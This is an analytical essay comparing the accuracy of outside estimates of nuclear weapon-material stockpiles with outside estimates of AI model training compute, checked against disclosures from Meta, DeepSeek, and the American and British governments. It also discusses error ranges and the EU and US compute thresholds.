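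They ran these ranges through a Monte Carlo simulation. The standard deviation was only 0.14 tonnes, which they thought was too small, so they reported the full range of 1.6 to 2.4 tonnes. Even that was probably too narrow. In January 2018, IPFM published Hui Zhang's new study of China's production, and IPFM's figure for China is now around 3 tonnes. To make that much, the reactors would have had to produce about 55 percent more heat than the simulation's central value, or run for longer than assumed. Nobody can say which estimate is closer to the truth, because China keeps details of one of the reactors secret.

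India was one of the countries whose production IPFM recalculated in 2010, but it has not published a military total that could show whether the new estimates were more accurate than the old ones.

### Gaps in the official accounts

Even a government that measures its own material can't say exactly how much it has. When the Department of Energy declared its plutonium in 1996, its records showed 2.75 tonnes (344 significant quantities) more than it could find. Nearly all the difference arose at Hanford and Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for weapons.

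Much of the difference dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when measurements were poor, so it doesn't mean that somebody stole the plutonium. Plutonium stuck in pipes and equipment, and operators could only roughly estimate how much went into mixed waste. Errors could also produce a surplus. Rocky Flats recorded a shortage of 192 kg in one year of the early 1970s and a surplus of 198 kg in another. But a theft of a few kilograms would not stand out among errors of this size.

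According to Inside Defense, a later official update reduced the gap in the plutonium accounts to 2.4 tonnes, because workers had recovered plutonium while closing buildings at Rocky Flats and Hanford. The same update raised the estimate of plutonium in waste from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. Most of the increase was material the government had newly decided to throw away, but about 1.2 tonnes came from higher estimates for old waste at the two sites. The HEU accounts have a similar gap of about 3 tonnes.

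British auditors found more plutonium than the records implied. *Plutonium and Aldermaston* reports that the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston had recorded 16.83 tonnes of plutonium coming in over the years and 13.61 going out. That should have left 3.22 tonnes, but the auditors found 3.51. The extra 0.29 tonnes is 1.7 percent of recorded arrivals, which the Ministry of Defence considered reasonable for such a long period with so few early records.

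Missing records limit what any government can do about this. The British ministry has acknowledged that some of its early records have not survived, and Albright and colleagues report that the United States destroyed some of its reactor operating records. They suspect that Russia's records may be worse. Soviet plants' income from the state depended on their output, which gave managers a reason to overstate it, so Russia's records could list plutonium that was never produced.

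The two governments' records can also conflict. In 1994 the US government said that Britain had supplied the reactor-grade plutonium for an American nuclear test in 1962. A British minister told Parliament that the plutonium had come from Calder Hall and Chapelcross. But Albright and colleagues found no record of either site making reactor-grade plutonium before 1962, and the fuel had not stayed in the reactors long enough to produce it.

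### Checking a declaration against reactor graphite

Inspectors who do not trust the records can look for evidence in the reactor itself. IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* discusses such methods under the name "nuclear archaeology". The best-known method uses the graphite in many plutonium production reactors. Much of the graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life, so its atoms absorb neutrons whenever the reactor runs.

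Even very pure graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons easily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the share of boron-10 falls as the reactor runs. The fraction that remains depends on the total number of neutrons that have passed through:

$$\text{fraction remaining} = e^{-\sigma \Phi}$$

Φ is the neutron exposure, in neutrons per square centimetre, and σ measures how readily the isotope absorbs neutrons. For boron-10 and slow neutrons, σ is about 3.8×10⁻²¹ square centimetres. After an exposure of 10²¹, only about 2 percent of the boron-10 is left, so further exposure becomes hard to measure. The same exposure turns less than 1 percent of titanium-48 into titanium-49, so titanium is more useful in a reactor that has run for decades.

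Inspectors would take small samples from different parts of the core, measure the isotopes, and calculate the neutron exposure at each point. They would then use a computer model of the reactor to estimate plutonium production from the exposure, since the uranium in the fuel absorbed neutrons from the same supply. If the estimate is well above the declared production, the government has either hidden some plutonium or described the reactor's use incorrectly.

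Inspectors still need to know what was in the core, because lithium used to make tritium would change how much plutonium corresponds to a given exposure, just as it changes how much corresponds to a given amount of heat. The method also measures only production, so it cannot detect plutonium that a country bought or show how much it later lost. It does not work for HEU. Inspectors would instead have to weigh and sample the stored tails, which hold more than a third of the uranium-235 in von Hippel's balance.

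The graphite method could be very useful in Russia, where 13 of the plutonium production reactors used graphite, and at Yongbyon. All nine production reactors at Hanford used graphite too. But the method can't be used at Savannah River, where the 1986 estimate was furthest off, or at Dimona, where analysts disagree most about reactor power, because the reactors at both sites used heavy water, which operators can drain and replace.

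## How the compute estimates compare with developers' disclosures

The American and British governments declared their stocks of nuclear material after outside analysts had published estimates, so the declarations tested how accurate those estimates were. The AI developers Meta and DeepSeek have also disclosed a lot, but in the same papers that introduced their models. Anyone who estimates the compute of these models therefore starts from the developers' own figures.

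Analysts can still check their estimates in three ways. They can use two methods to estimate the compute of a model whose details have been disclosed, and see whether the results agree. This tests the methods but not the guesses analysts have to make when a developer discloses little. They can also wait for a developer to disclose something about a model whose compute they have already estimated, which tests both the methods and the guesses. Or they can look at how much an estimate changed when better evidence appeared, which shows roughly how wrong the old estimate was if the new one is right.

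### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Its paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the size as 405 billion parameters and the training budget as 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes, puts the training data at 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

$$6 \times 4.05 \times 10^{11} \times 1.56 \times 10^{13} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

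This match proves little, because Meta probably got its figure from much the same formula. Epoch AI tried several software tools meant to count a model's operations during training, and none was reliable. The US Department of Energy could measure plutonium at the plants that separated it, but AI developers, like outside estimators, normally have to calculate a model's training compute.

Chip-hours are better evidence, since a developer can simply log them. Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours for this model. It also gives the utilization in each stage of pretraining: 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384, and 38 percent in a stage with very long texts. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit, so at 40 percent utilization:

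$$30.84 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about 16 percent more than the count from model size and training data. The two would agree exactly only if average utilization were about 35 percent, which is lower than Meta reports for any stage.

One possible reason for the gap is that Meta measured utilization while the cluster was running normally but included time lost to breakdowns and restarts in the chip-hours. Another is that the chip-hours include training after pretraining, which Meta's token counts exclude.

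The gap may also arise because the six-operation rule leaves out part of the attention computation. NVIDIA counts 2.17×10¹⁶ operations for each text of 8,192 tokens, or about 2.65×10¹² per token, while the rule gives 2.43×10¹². Using NVIDIA's count raises the total to 4.1×10²⁵ FLOP and the implied utilization to almost 38 percent, which removes more than half of the gap.

The rule is less accurate for the long-text stage, where each text was 131,072 tokens. If attention operations per token grow in proportion to text length, NVIDIA's way of counting would more than double the total operations per token in that stage. The effect on the training total depends on how many of the tokens Meta used there.

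The two methods are also not fully independent. NVIDIA calculates utilization by dividing a model's operations by the time taken and the chips' peak speed, and it gets the number of operations from a formula. An analyst who multiplies chip-hours by a developer's reported utilization is therefore partly recovering the developer's own count of operations. The Llama comparison is a good check that Meta's figures for chips, hours and tokens are consistent, but it does little to confirm that six is the right number of operations per parameter per token.

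### The smaller Llama models

Meta trained two smaller models in the series on the same kind of chip and also disclosed their chip-hours. It reports the training data as "15T+" tokens, so the table uses 15 trillion for the smaller models.

| Model | From size and data (FLOP) | H100-hours | Implied utilization | From chip-hours at 40 percent (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2×10²³ | 1.46 million | 14% | 2.1×10²⁴ |
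| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3×10²⁴ | 7.0 million | 25% | 1.0×10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 35% | 4.4×10²⁵ |

An analyst who knew the exact chip-hours for the 8B model and assumed 40 percent utilization would get an estimate almost three times too high. Attention is a larger share of the work in a small model, and later training may account for some of the hours. These two factors probably don't fully explain the low utilization, so the chips may also have run less efficiently. A utilization rate taken from very large runs can be badly wrong for a smaller one, even with the same developer and the same chips.

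### DeepSeek-V3

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to check the developer's figures against each other. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, of which 2.664 million went to pretraining, 119,000 to extending the context length, and 5,000 to post-training.

DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. Its cluster of 2,048 chips would need about 54 days for this, consistent with its statement that pretraining took less than two months. The total excludes earlier research and experiments.

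The count from size and data is:

$$6 \times 3.7 \times 10^{10} \times 1.48 \times 10^{13} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Averaged over all 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 3.3×10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, this is 33 percent of the 16-bit peak but 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit and kept some parts in higher precision.

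An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and used SemiAnalysis's typical rates for 16-bit training, with 40 percent utilization, would have estimated 4.0×10²⁴ FLOP, about 20 percent too high. Using the rates for 8-bit training, which DeepSeek did use, with 35 percent utilization would have given a worse estimate of 7.0×10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the actual figure.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a more detailed count of about 250 billion training operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion by the six-operation rule. That raises the total to 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP and the implied 16-bit utilization to 37 percent. For Llama 405B, the paper's count is less than 1 percent above the rule's, so the rule's undercount depends on the model's design as well as the length of the texts.

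An outside formula was about as accurate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated 2.9×10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, both 10 to 12 percent too low. The paper calls the agreement "remarkably good", but the paper came out almost a year after DeepSeek published its own figures.

### The factor of two

Epoch AI grew out of a 2022 paper by its founders, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues), which collected compute figures for 123 notable AI systems. Many of the figures were the founders' own estimates, and they expected most of the estimates to be accurate "within a factor of about two".

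For "a few models" whose developers had published enough information, Epoch AI reports that compute estimates based on operations and on chip time never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. The two estimates would also be well within that factor of each other for the largest Llama model and for DeepSeek-V3 in 16-bit, but they would differ by more for Llama 3.1 8B and for DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit.

Agreement between methods on a few well-documented models is weak evidence for a claim about most of 123 systems. When a paper omits the training time or the type of chip, the analyst has to guess, which can add errors that don't show up in the comparison.

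Sevilla and colleagues also noted that they had received few suggested corrections since making the dataset public. In the same sentence, they wrote that they "expect this to be a significant source of error", which makes sense only if a "not" is missing. The dataset included the reasoning behind each estimate, so readers could catch arithmetic mistakes. But only someone at the company could have known that a guess about an unpublished detail was wrong, and that person might not have been free to say so.

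Estimates accurate to within a factor of two were good enough for measuring growth over decades, as they wanted to do. When they calculated the trends, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between a half and two to see how much errors of that size would matter. Compute had been doubling about every six months since 2010, so an error of a factor of two moves a model by about six months on the chart.

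Epoch AI is more cautious today. Even the most certain estimates in its database have a 90 percent margin of error of a factor of three in either direction.

### A larger test, using carbon emissions

Wang and colleagues made a much larger comparison with developers' figures, for carbon emissions. They estimated the emissions from training 292 open models, in most cases by using training compute, and compared the results with the developers' published figures. About 74 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure, and 82 percent were within a factor of three. The actual accuracy is somewhat worse, because they had first removed unreliable disclosures and the most extreme errors.

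The team estimated that training Llama 3.1 405B emitted 8,176 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 8 percent below Meta's figure of 8,930. For the earlier Llama 3 70B, the estimate was 1,010 tonnes, little more than half of the published 1,900. The errors in compute may well be smaller, because the team also had to estimate the chips' power consumption, the data center's overhead, and how clean the local electricity was to get from compute to emissions.

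The published figures may also be calculations rather than measurements. If each H100 used its full 700 watts for every hour Meta reports, each of the three Llama 3.1 models caused about 0.41 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour. That the ratio is the same for each model suggests that Meta multiplied chip-hours by fixed numbers instead of reading a meter. The comparison would then test one calculation against another based on better information.

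Wang and colleagues also tested how much their estimates changed when they withheld some of the data. Ninety percent of the estimates changed by no more than a factor of about 1.2 when they withheld part of the data, and by no more than a factor of about two when they withheld nearly all of it. The estimates thus agreed with one another better than with the developers' figures, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on agreement between two methods as evidence of accuracy.

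### Guessing what a developer keeps secret

An analyst can test an estimation method on open models by treating a disclosed figure as unknown, guessing it, and checking how far off the result is. The amount of training data is a good figure to test because a common rule of thumb says that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter. The outside formula for DeepSeek-V3 applied this rule to the model's total parameters, and its result was close to the disclosed figure.

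It would have done worse on other models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists the size, training tokens and compute of 15 models, including Trinity Large and Alibaba's Qwen3 series. All its compute figures come from the six-operation rule, and it gives no chip-hours to check them against, but the token counts are useful:

| Model | Total parameters | Tokens by the rule of thumb | Actual tokens |
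|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 13.4 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 8.1 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 8 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.16 trillion | 36 trillion |

The compute estimate would be about half the right figure for Llama and Trinity Large, and too low by a factor of 225 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B is a small model, but it took an estimated 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP to train, half as much as DeepSeek-V3.

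Meta did not follow the rule because its own experiments gave a different result. It trained many small models, found the best balance of size and data at each compute level, and extrapolated the pattern to 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. At that scale, the predicted best model had 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. The experiments also showed that moderate departures from this balance would have little effect on performance, so even an analyst who had Meta's curve couldn't be sure which balance the company had chosen.

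Counting only active parameters makes the ratio of training tokens to parameters even harder to guess. It is about 39 for Llama 405B, 400 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1,300 for Trinity Large. Nesov's estimates for Claude assumed 120 and later 60, both well within the range developers have used.

An analyst could also start from the size of the cluster. Meta's paper describes a cluster of 24,576 H100s, of which the largest Llama run used at most 16,384. Assuming that the whole cluster ran for 90 days at 40 percent utilization gives 7.6×10²⁵ FLOP, twice the correct figure. The same assumptions for DeepSeek's 2,048 chips give 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.9 times too high even though the number of chips is correct. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization instead gives 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than three times too high and would put DeepSeek-V3 over the EU's compute threshold.

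All these guesses use assumptions that analysts commonly make about closed models. The error is a factor of two to three even when the exact chips are public, so an error margin of a factor of two looks optimistic for a model whose developer has disclosed neither its chips nor its data.

### Estimates made before a disclosure

Epoch AI approximated a test of estimates made before disclosure by leaving models out of its benchmark curves and then estimating their compute from their benchmark scores. These were fair tests of the curves, but the analysts already knew the models' compute when they designed the method, and they could use only models whose developers had disclosed enough to check the estimates.

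McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the company's 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which comes closer to a real test of the estimates. Nesov had already guessed 3×10²⁶ for the Claude Opus 4 models. If McCandlish's statement covers the Opus 4 models released in 2026, Nesov's guess was at least three times the actual figure for them. The error could be much larger, because McCandlish gave only an upper limit. His statement also doesn't confirm Nesov's new figure of about 7×10²⁵, because Nesov chose that figure to fit it.

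The same remark can't be used to test Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP for the original Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic released that model in 2025. But it does make the estimate look somewhat high, assuming Anthropic's newer models generally took more compute than its older ones.

Jensen Huang's figure for GPT-4 also came after an outside estimate, but Huang runs Nvidia, which made the chips, and doesn't speak for OpenAI, which trained the model.

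Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5 seems to have come true, but it would still have been correct if Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-4.5 had been off by a factor of three.

In these cases, no developer published a total in FLOP for a closed model that outsiders had already estimated. The American plutonium declaration gave an amount for each site and each year, so von Hippel could later work out that the 1986 estimate was wrong for Savannah River, and why. A disclosure of "less than 10²⁶" can show that an estimate was too high, but it doesn't help an analyst find out whether the mistake was in the model's size, the data or the utilization.

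### Revised estimates

Compute estimates can depend heavily on the method used. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's later evidence on the cluster and the length of the training run implies two to nine times as much compute as the figure in its earlier list. OpenAI has not confirmed either estimate.

Nesov revised the estimate for Claude about fourfold in the other direction. Both changes are larger than the factor of two that Sevilla and colleagues expected for most models in 2022, but these are two of the harder cases, and neither developer has published its model's size or training data.

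Estimates of the overall trend have held up better. Sevilla and colleagues analysed 31 models from the period Amodei and Hernandez had studied and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the earlier pair's 3.4. When they included models up to early 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months.

The slower growth came mainly from adding newer models, not from finding that the old estimates were wrong. Sevilla and colleagues prefer to explain the 3.4-month doubling time by a separate group of unusually large models that appeared in late 2015 and made growth look faster than it was for ordinary models. They weren't confident about where to draw the line between the two groups. Neither explanation requires large errors in the compute estimates for individual models, and random errors partly cancel out in a trend anyway.

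### Open models and closed ones

The models that analysts can check are not representative of those they want to know about. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their dataset leaned toward systems described in academic papers and that they had less information about closed commercial ones. The largest model checked here, Llama 3.1 405B, used less than a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

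DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2 percent. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 therefore test the estimation methods on runs that were largely pretraining, where compute depends mostly on the amount of text and the number of parameters. Newer models can use much more of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which the chips run less efficiently and a count of training tokens misses much of the work. For this reason, the methods' accuracy on 2024 models doesn't carry over to newer ones.

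It is hard to say exactly how many developers disclose their compute, partly because a "known" value may be an outsider's estimate. Epoch AI had compute figures, including its own estimates, for 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023 (63 percent). Coverage has since worsened for the most important models. Ritchie pointed out in 2026 that almost none of the past year's leading models had a figure.

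Developers of open models often disclose a model's size but rarely anything that would help check a calculation. Wang and colleagues found that only 2,422 of the more than two million entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had a field for carbon emissions. Many of the other entries are copies or converted versions that involved no new training, so the share is higher among original models. The team also found many errors and inconsistencies in the figures that developers published.

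Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers and engineers to report compute consistently. It argued that this would help separate the effect of scale from that of better methods, and would give regulators information they could use. For checking estimates, the figures used to calculate a FLOP total would be more useful than the total itself. For example, Meta's chip-hours revealed that its smaller models were trained at low utilization, which a total alone would not have shown.

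The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute and time they used for training and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request, but it does not require them to publish it. The AI Office could therefore compare outsiders' estimates with the developers' own numbers, including for closed models. It could then publish the typical size of the error without revealing any one company's figure.

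## Error ranges and sources of error compared

Nuclear analysts usually state a margin of error in tonnes, while Epoch AI states how many times higher or lower the true figure could be. Dividing the top of each range by the bottom puts the two kinds of estimate on the same scale. The table uses IPFM's 2010 estimates of total production for weapons and the 90 percent ranges that Epoch AI attaches to the three confidence labels in its database.

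| Estimate | Stated range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Russian HEU | 1,250 ± 120 tonnes | 1.2 |
| Chinese HEU | 20 ± 4 tonnes | 1.5 |
| Chinese plutonium | 2 ± 0.5 tonnes | 1.7 |
| Pakistani HEU | 2.7 ± 1 tonnes | 2.2 |
| Compute labelled "confident" | factor of 3 either way | 9 |
| Compute labelled "likely" | factor of 10 either way | 100 |
| Compute labelled "speculative" | factor of 31 either way | about 1,000 |

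Even the Pakistani range is much narrower than the range for Epoch's most certain compute estimates. Some of that difference reflects a real difference in uncertainty, but some comes from how the two groups set their ranges.

### How analysts arrive at a range

Albright and colleagues called the error margins in their 1997 book "mainly indicative". They meant each margin only to suggest how much confidence a figure deserved. They did not calculate the margins with formal statistics, so readers can't tell how often the true values should fall within them.

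Albright and colleagues distinguished unavoidable uncertainty from uncertainty caused by secrecy. For example, nobody knows exactly how much plutonium is in spent fuel until a plant separates it. Much of the remaining uncertainty would disappear if governments published what they knew, though Albright and colleagues thought some governments did not know precisely what they had.

The 2010 margin for Russian HEU does come from a calculation, but the calculation starts with a guess. IPFM estimated that Soviet plants had done 400 million SWU of enrichment work by the time they stopped making HEU for weapons. Fuel for power stations, ships and research reactors took 136 million, which left 264 million for weapon-grade uranium. The panel assumed that its figure of 400 million was accurate to 5 percent, or 20 million SWU. Uncertainty about the other uses raised this to 22 million, equivalent to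 110 tonnes of HEU. The panel also assumed a 5 percent error in the tails assay, worth another 40 tonnes, and combined the two as independent errors:

$$\sqrt{110^2 + 40^2} \approx 117 \text{ tonnes}$$

This calculation does not test the 5 percent uncertainty in total enrichment work. If that uncertainty were 10 percent, the margin would be about 210 tonnes. For China's HEU, IPFM simply assumed an uncertainty of 20 percent.

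IPFM also does not give a confidence level for its 120-tonne margin of error. If 120 tonnes is one standard deviation, a 90 percent range like Epoch's would be plus or minus about 200 tonnes.

Epoch AI's ranges have a more definite meaning, since the true value should fall inside them nine times out of ten. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if the developer reported the figure, or if the analyst had to guess only the utilization. An unknown number format can lower the label to "likely". MedBERT's developers, for example, reported training it for a week on one V100 chip, but not which number format they used or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Those two details could change the estimate fourfold. An estimate is usually "speculative" if the analyst had to guess the hardware and the training time.

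The width of each range depends only on the estimate's label, so a range can be far too wide for an individual model. The GPT-4 estimate of 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP is labeled speculative, which gives it a range of about 7×10²³ to 6.5×10²⁶. Neither end is believable for GPT-4, because the bottom is less than Meta used for its small Llama 3.1 8B and the top is more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

The label covers a model's size and the amount of its training data as well as its compute, and Epoch sets it by the least certain of the three. A model can therefore be labelled "speculative" even if its compute is well known. Epoch's range specifically for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute was a factor of about three either way, although the main evidence was a vague remark about cost.

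### Warheads and months

The Russian margin of 120 tonnes contains about 108 tonnes of uranium-235, or 4,300 significant quantities. (Albright and colleagues define a significant quantity as 25 kg of HEU rather than 25 kg of uranium-235, which would give 4,800.) Pakistan's margin of 1 tonne is only 36 significant quantities, but it matters more for judging what the country could do. Albright and colleagues estimate that a typical modern warhead contains 15 to 30 kg of HEU, so 1 tonne is enough for 33 to 67 warheads. Pakistan's whole estimated production would be enough for 90 to 180.

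IPFM estimates that Russia had 770 tonnes left in 2010, with the same margin of 120 tonnes. Even the bottom of that range is enough for more than 20,000 warheads at 30 kg each, so the margin hardly affects an assessment of Russia's military power. It would matter a great deal in a disarmament agreement, though, because, as IPFM notes, even a 1 percent error in reconstructing the American or Russian stock would amount to hundreds of warheads.

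IAEA inspectors try to account for material to within one significant quantity a year in each area they monitor. Albright and colleagues did not aim for that precision. They also warned against judging a stockpile's importance by its weight, since 50 kg in one country can be more worrying than 50 tonnes in another.

Errors in compute estimates can be expressed as months of growth. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months. At that rate, a factor of 3 is about 8 months of growth, a factor of 10 is 17 months, and a factor of 31 is 26 months. A speculative estimate, which could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, therefore covers a range of more than four years. The growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, so a factor of 3 could represent 7 to 10 months.

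### Legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, also used 10²⁶.

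An estimate only has to show whether a model is above or below a threshold, so it can be less accurate when the model is far from it. The table gives the estimates that would be enough to show this for the EU threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, every figure is ten times higher.

| Possible error in the estimate | Below 10²⁵ if the estimate is under | Above 10²⁵ if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|
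| 30 percent | 7.7×10²⁴ | 1.4×10²⁵ |
| Factor of 3 | 3.3×10²⁴ | 3×10²⁵ |
| Factor of 10 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Factor of 31 | 3.2×10²³ | 3.1×10²⁶ |

Even if their estimates are off by a factor of 3, Llama 3.1 405B (3.8×10²⁵ FLOP) is above the EU threshold and Grok 3 (4.6×10²⁶) is above the US threshold. DeepSeek-V3 (3.3×10²⁴) would also remain below the EU threshold, but only just. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10²⁶) is labelled speculative, and analysts relying on that label alone could not tell whether the model is above or below either threshold.

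The 30 percent in the table comes from European Commission (2025) guidelines, which let developers use any estimation method if, in their "best judgement", the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. Developers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

A developer with full records should be able to meet this standard for an ordinary pretraining run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, found that for Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed count that allowed for the longer texts in its training differed by only about 6 percent from a count using the simple rule of six operations per parameter per token.

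However, one of the European Commission's own worked examples may miss the 30 percent margin. The example is an unnamed language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilization and gets 6.5×10²³ FLOP. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply that its utilization was only about 14 percent. At that rate, the total for the Commission's example would be 1.8×10²³ FLOP, less than a third as much. To be sure of meeting the 30 percent standard, developers would need to measure utilization rather than assume it.

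Regulators would also have trouble enforcing the margin. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for two estimates, one based on hardware and one on the model's size and data, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. They note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a very strict test would raise false alarms. But a developer that used 5×10²⁵ FLOP could understate one of the estimates as 9×10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold, and the gap would be less than sixfold, too small to fail the test.

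### Which errors average out

| Source of error | Weapon material | Training compute | Averages out over many years or models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden facilities | An undiscovered enrichment hall | A second site used for the same run | No |
| Machine performance | Reactor power, SWU per centrifuge | Utilization, number format | Only if the errors are independent |
| Time in operation | Start and stop dates | Length of the run | Partly |
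| Other uses | Tritium, reactor fuel | Experiments, other models, users | Only if the errors are independent |
| Outside transfers | Material from another country | Another developer's model or its output | No, but one transfer matters less as a stock grows |
| Definitions | Whether naval fuel counts | Whether synthetic data counts | No |

Suppose an analyst's estimate of a plant's output is wrong by about 20 percent every year. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the total for ten years will be wrong by only about 6 percent. If the analyst used the same mistaken machine capacity every year, the total will still be wrong by about 20 percent.

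A single training run is too short for errors to cancel in this way, but they can cancel across many models. If 100 compute estimates each have an independent error of up to a factor of 3, their average (on a logarithmic scale) has an error of about a factor of 1.12. Epoch can therefore measure a trend far more accurately than the compute of any one model. A mistake that all the estimates share, such as assuming 40 percent utilization when 30 percent is typical, does not cancel.

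### Machines and running time

The size of a reactor's cooling towers may be a poor guide to its power. IPFM measured the six towers at China's Jiuquan plutonium reactor at about 30 metres across the top. Towers of that size could each remove 14 to 140 MWt of heat, so the reactor's power could be anywhere from 70 to 660 MWt. IPFM chose a design power of 250 MWt based on other evidence, including China's plan for three 80 MWt reactors at another site, apparently as a backup.

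Nvidia publishes the speed of its chips in data sheets, which removes this kind of doubt. The analyst still has to estimate utilization, which Erben and colleagues say is usually between 20 and 60 percent for language models. That threefold range is narrower than the ninefold range estimated from Jiuquan's cooling towers.

Errors in running time matter most when capacity is highest. The Soviet Union's first enrichment plant began with a capacity of about 0.01 million SWU a year, so a one-year error in its start date would change the 400 million SWU total by one part in 40,000. But earlier analysts assumed that China's Lanzhou plant had made HEU until 1987, while IPFM concluded that it switched to low-enriched uranium in 1980. If Lanzhou's capacity was by then about 180,000 SWU a year, as IPFM's account suggests, seven more years of production would have added about 6.5 tonnes of HEU, which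 is more than the 4-tonne margin on the Chinese estimate.

Estimates of a training run's length can't be wrong by many years, because the runs are short. Erben and colleagues put a typical recent run at two to four months. However, Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. An analyst who uses a typical length from models two years older would therefore get an estimate about half as large as it should be.

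### Subtracting other uses

When an analyst subtracts most of a total, a small error in the amount subtracted can become a large error in what is left. IPFM subtracted only about 34 percent of Soviet enrichment work for purposes other than weapon-grade uranium. Because about 66 percent was left, an error of three percentage points in the amount subtracted would change the estimate for weapon-grade uranium by less than 5 percent.

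OpenAI's final training runs accounted for only about 7 percent of its estimated spending on compute in 2024. An analyst who started from the total and misjudged this share by the same three points would get 4 or 10 percent, an error of more than 40 percent. This is a major reason why an estimate of one model's compute can be much less certain than an estimate of a national stockpile, even when the analyst knows the company's total computing power well.

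### Hidden sites and outside help

A single training run may use chips at several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

A developer could also hide a whole run that crosses a legal threshold. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes only about 3,200 H100s at 40 percent utilization, which need roughly 5 megawatts. Many such runs could fit in one large data center. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so monitoring only those companies would miss most of it.

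Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. But a cluster a third that size could reach the order's separate threshold for reporting models, 10²⁶ FLOP, in 90 days. Its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

Material that a country received from abroad is hard to detect from its own facilities, and an estimate of its production would not include it. IPFM reported in 2010 that the US government was still debating whether up to 300 kg of weapon-grade uranium had gone from an American naval fuel plant to Israel in the late 1960s. A.Q. Khan claimed that China gave Pakistan 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium in 1982, though many Chinese experts doubt it. That would be 2 percent of Pakistan's estimated production by 2010, but it would have been enough for a first bomb.

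AI developers can similarly build on an open model that another company trained, or pay to use a closed model and train on its answers. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can't use hardware records to measure work done on another company's machines. An outside analyst may not know that the developer used another company's model.

### Differences in definition

IPFM's estimate of 1,250 tonnes leaves out enriched uranium for naval, research and fast reactors, which was equivalent to another 220 tonnes of 90 percent HEU. Including it would raise the total by almost twice the stated margin of error, even with no new evidence about the plants.

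The effect can be far larger for compute. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate synthetic data that are not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests, separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and the training of a larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one.

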